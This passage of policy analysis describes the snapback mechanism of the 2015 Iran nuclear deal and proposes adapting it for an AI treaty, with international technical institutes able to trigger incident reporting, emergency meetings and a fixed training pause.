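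The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this problem by making UN sanctions return 30 days after a party complained that Iran had broken the deal, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month although Russia and China objected. Both countries then refused to recognise them, which shows that an automatic trigger can overcome a veto but can't make a powerful state carry out the result.

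An AI treaty could borrow the Iranian rule and give the decision to technical institutes from several countries, including at least one country where the developer is not based. Their finding would stand unless the members voted to overturn it. The first duties should be small enough for a reluctant government to accept, such as handing over incident records within three days and attending an emergency meeting within two weeks. A pause in training could follow for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless the members voted to extend it. The United States and China might still refuse to pause, even though they had already agreed to a short delay and the other members could see the test results.
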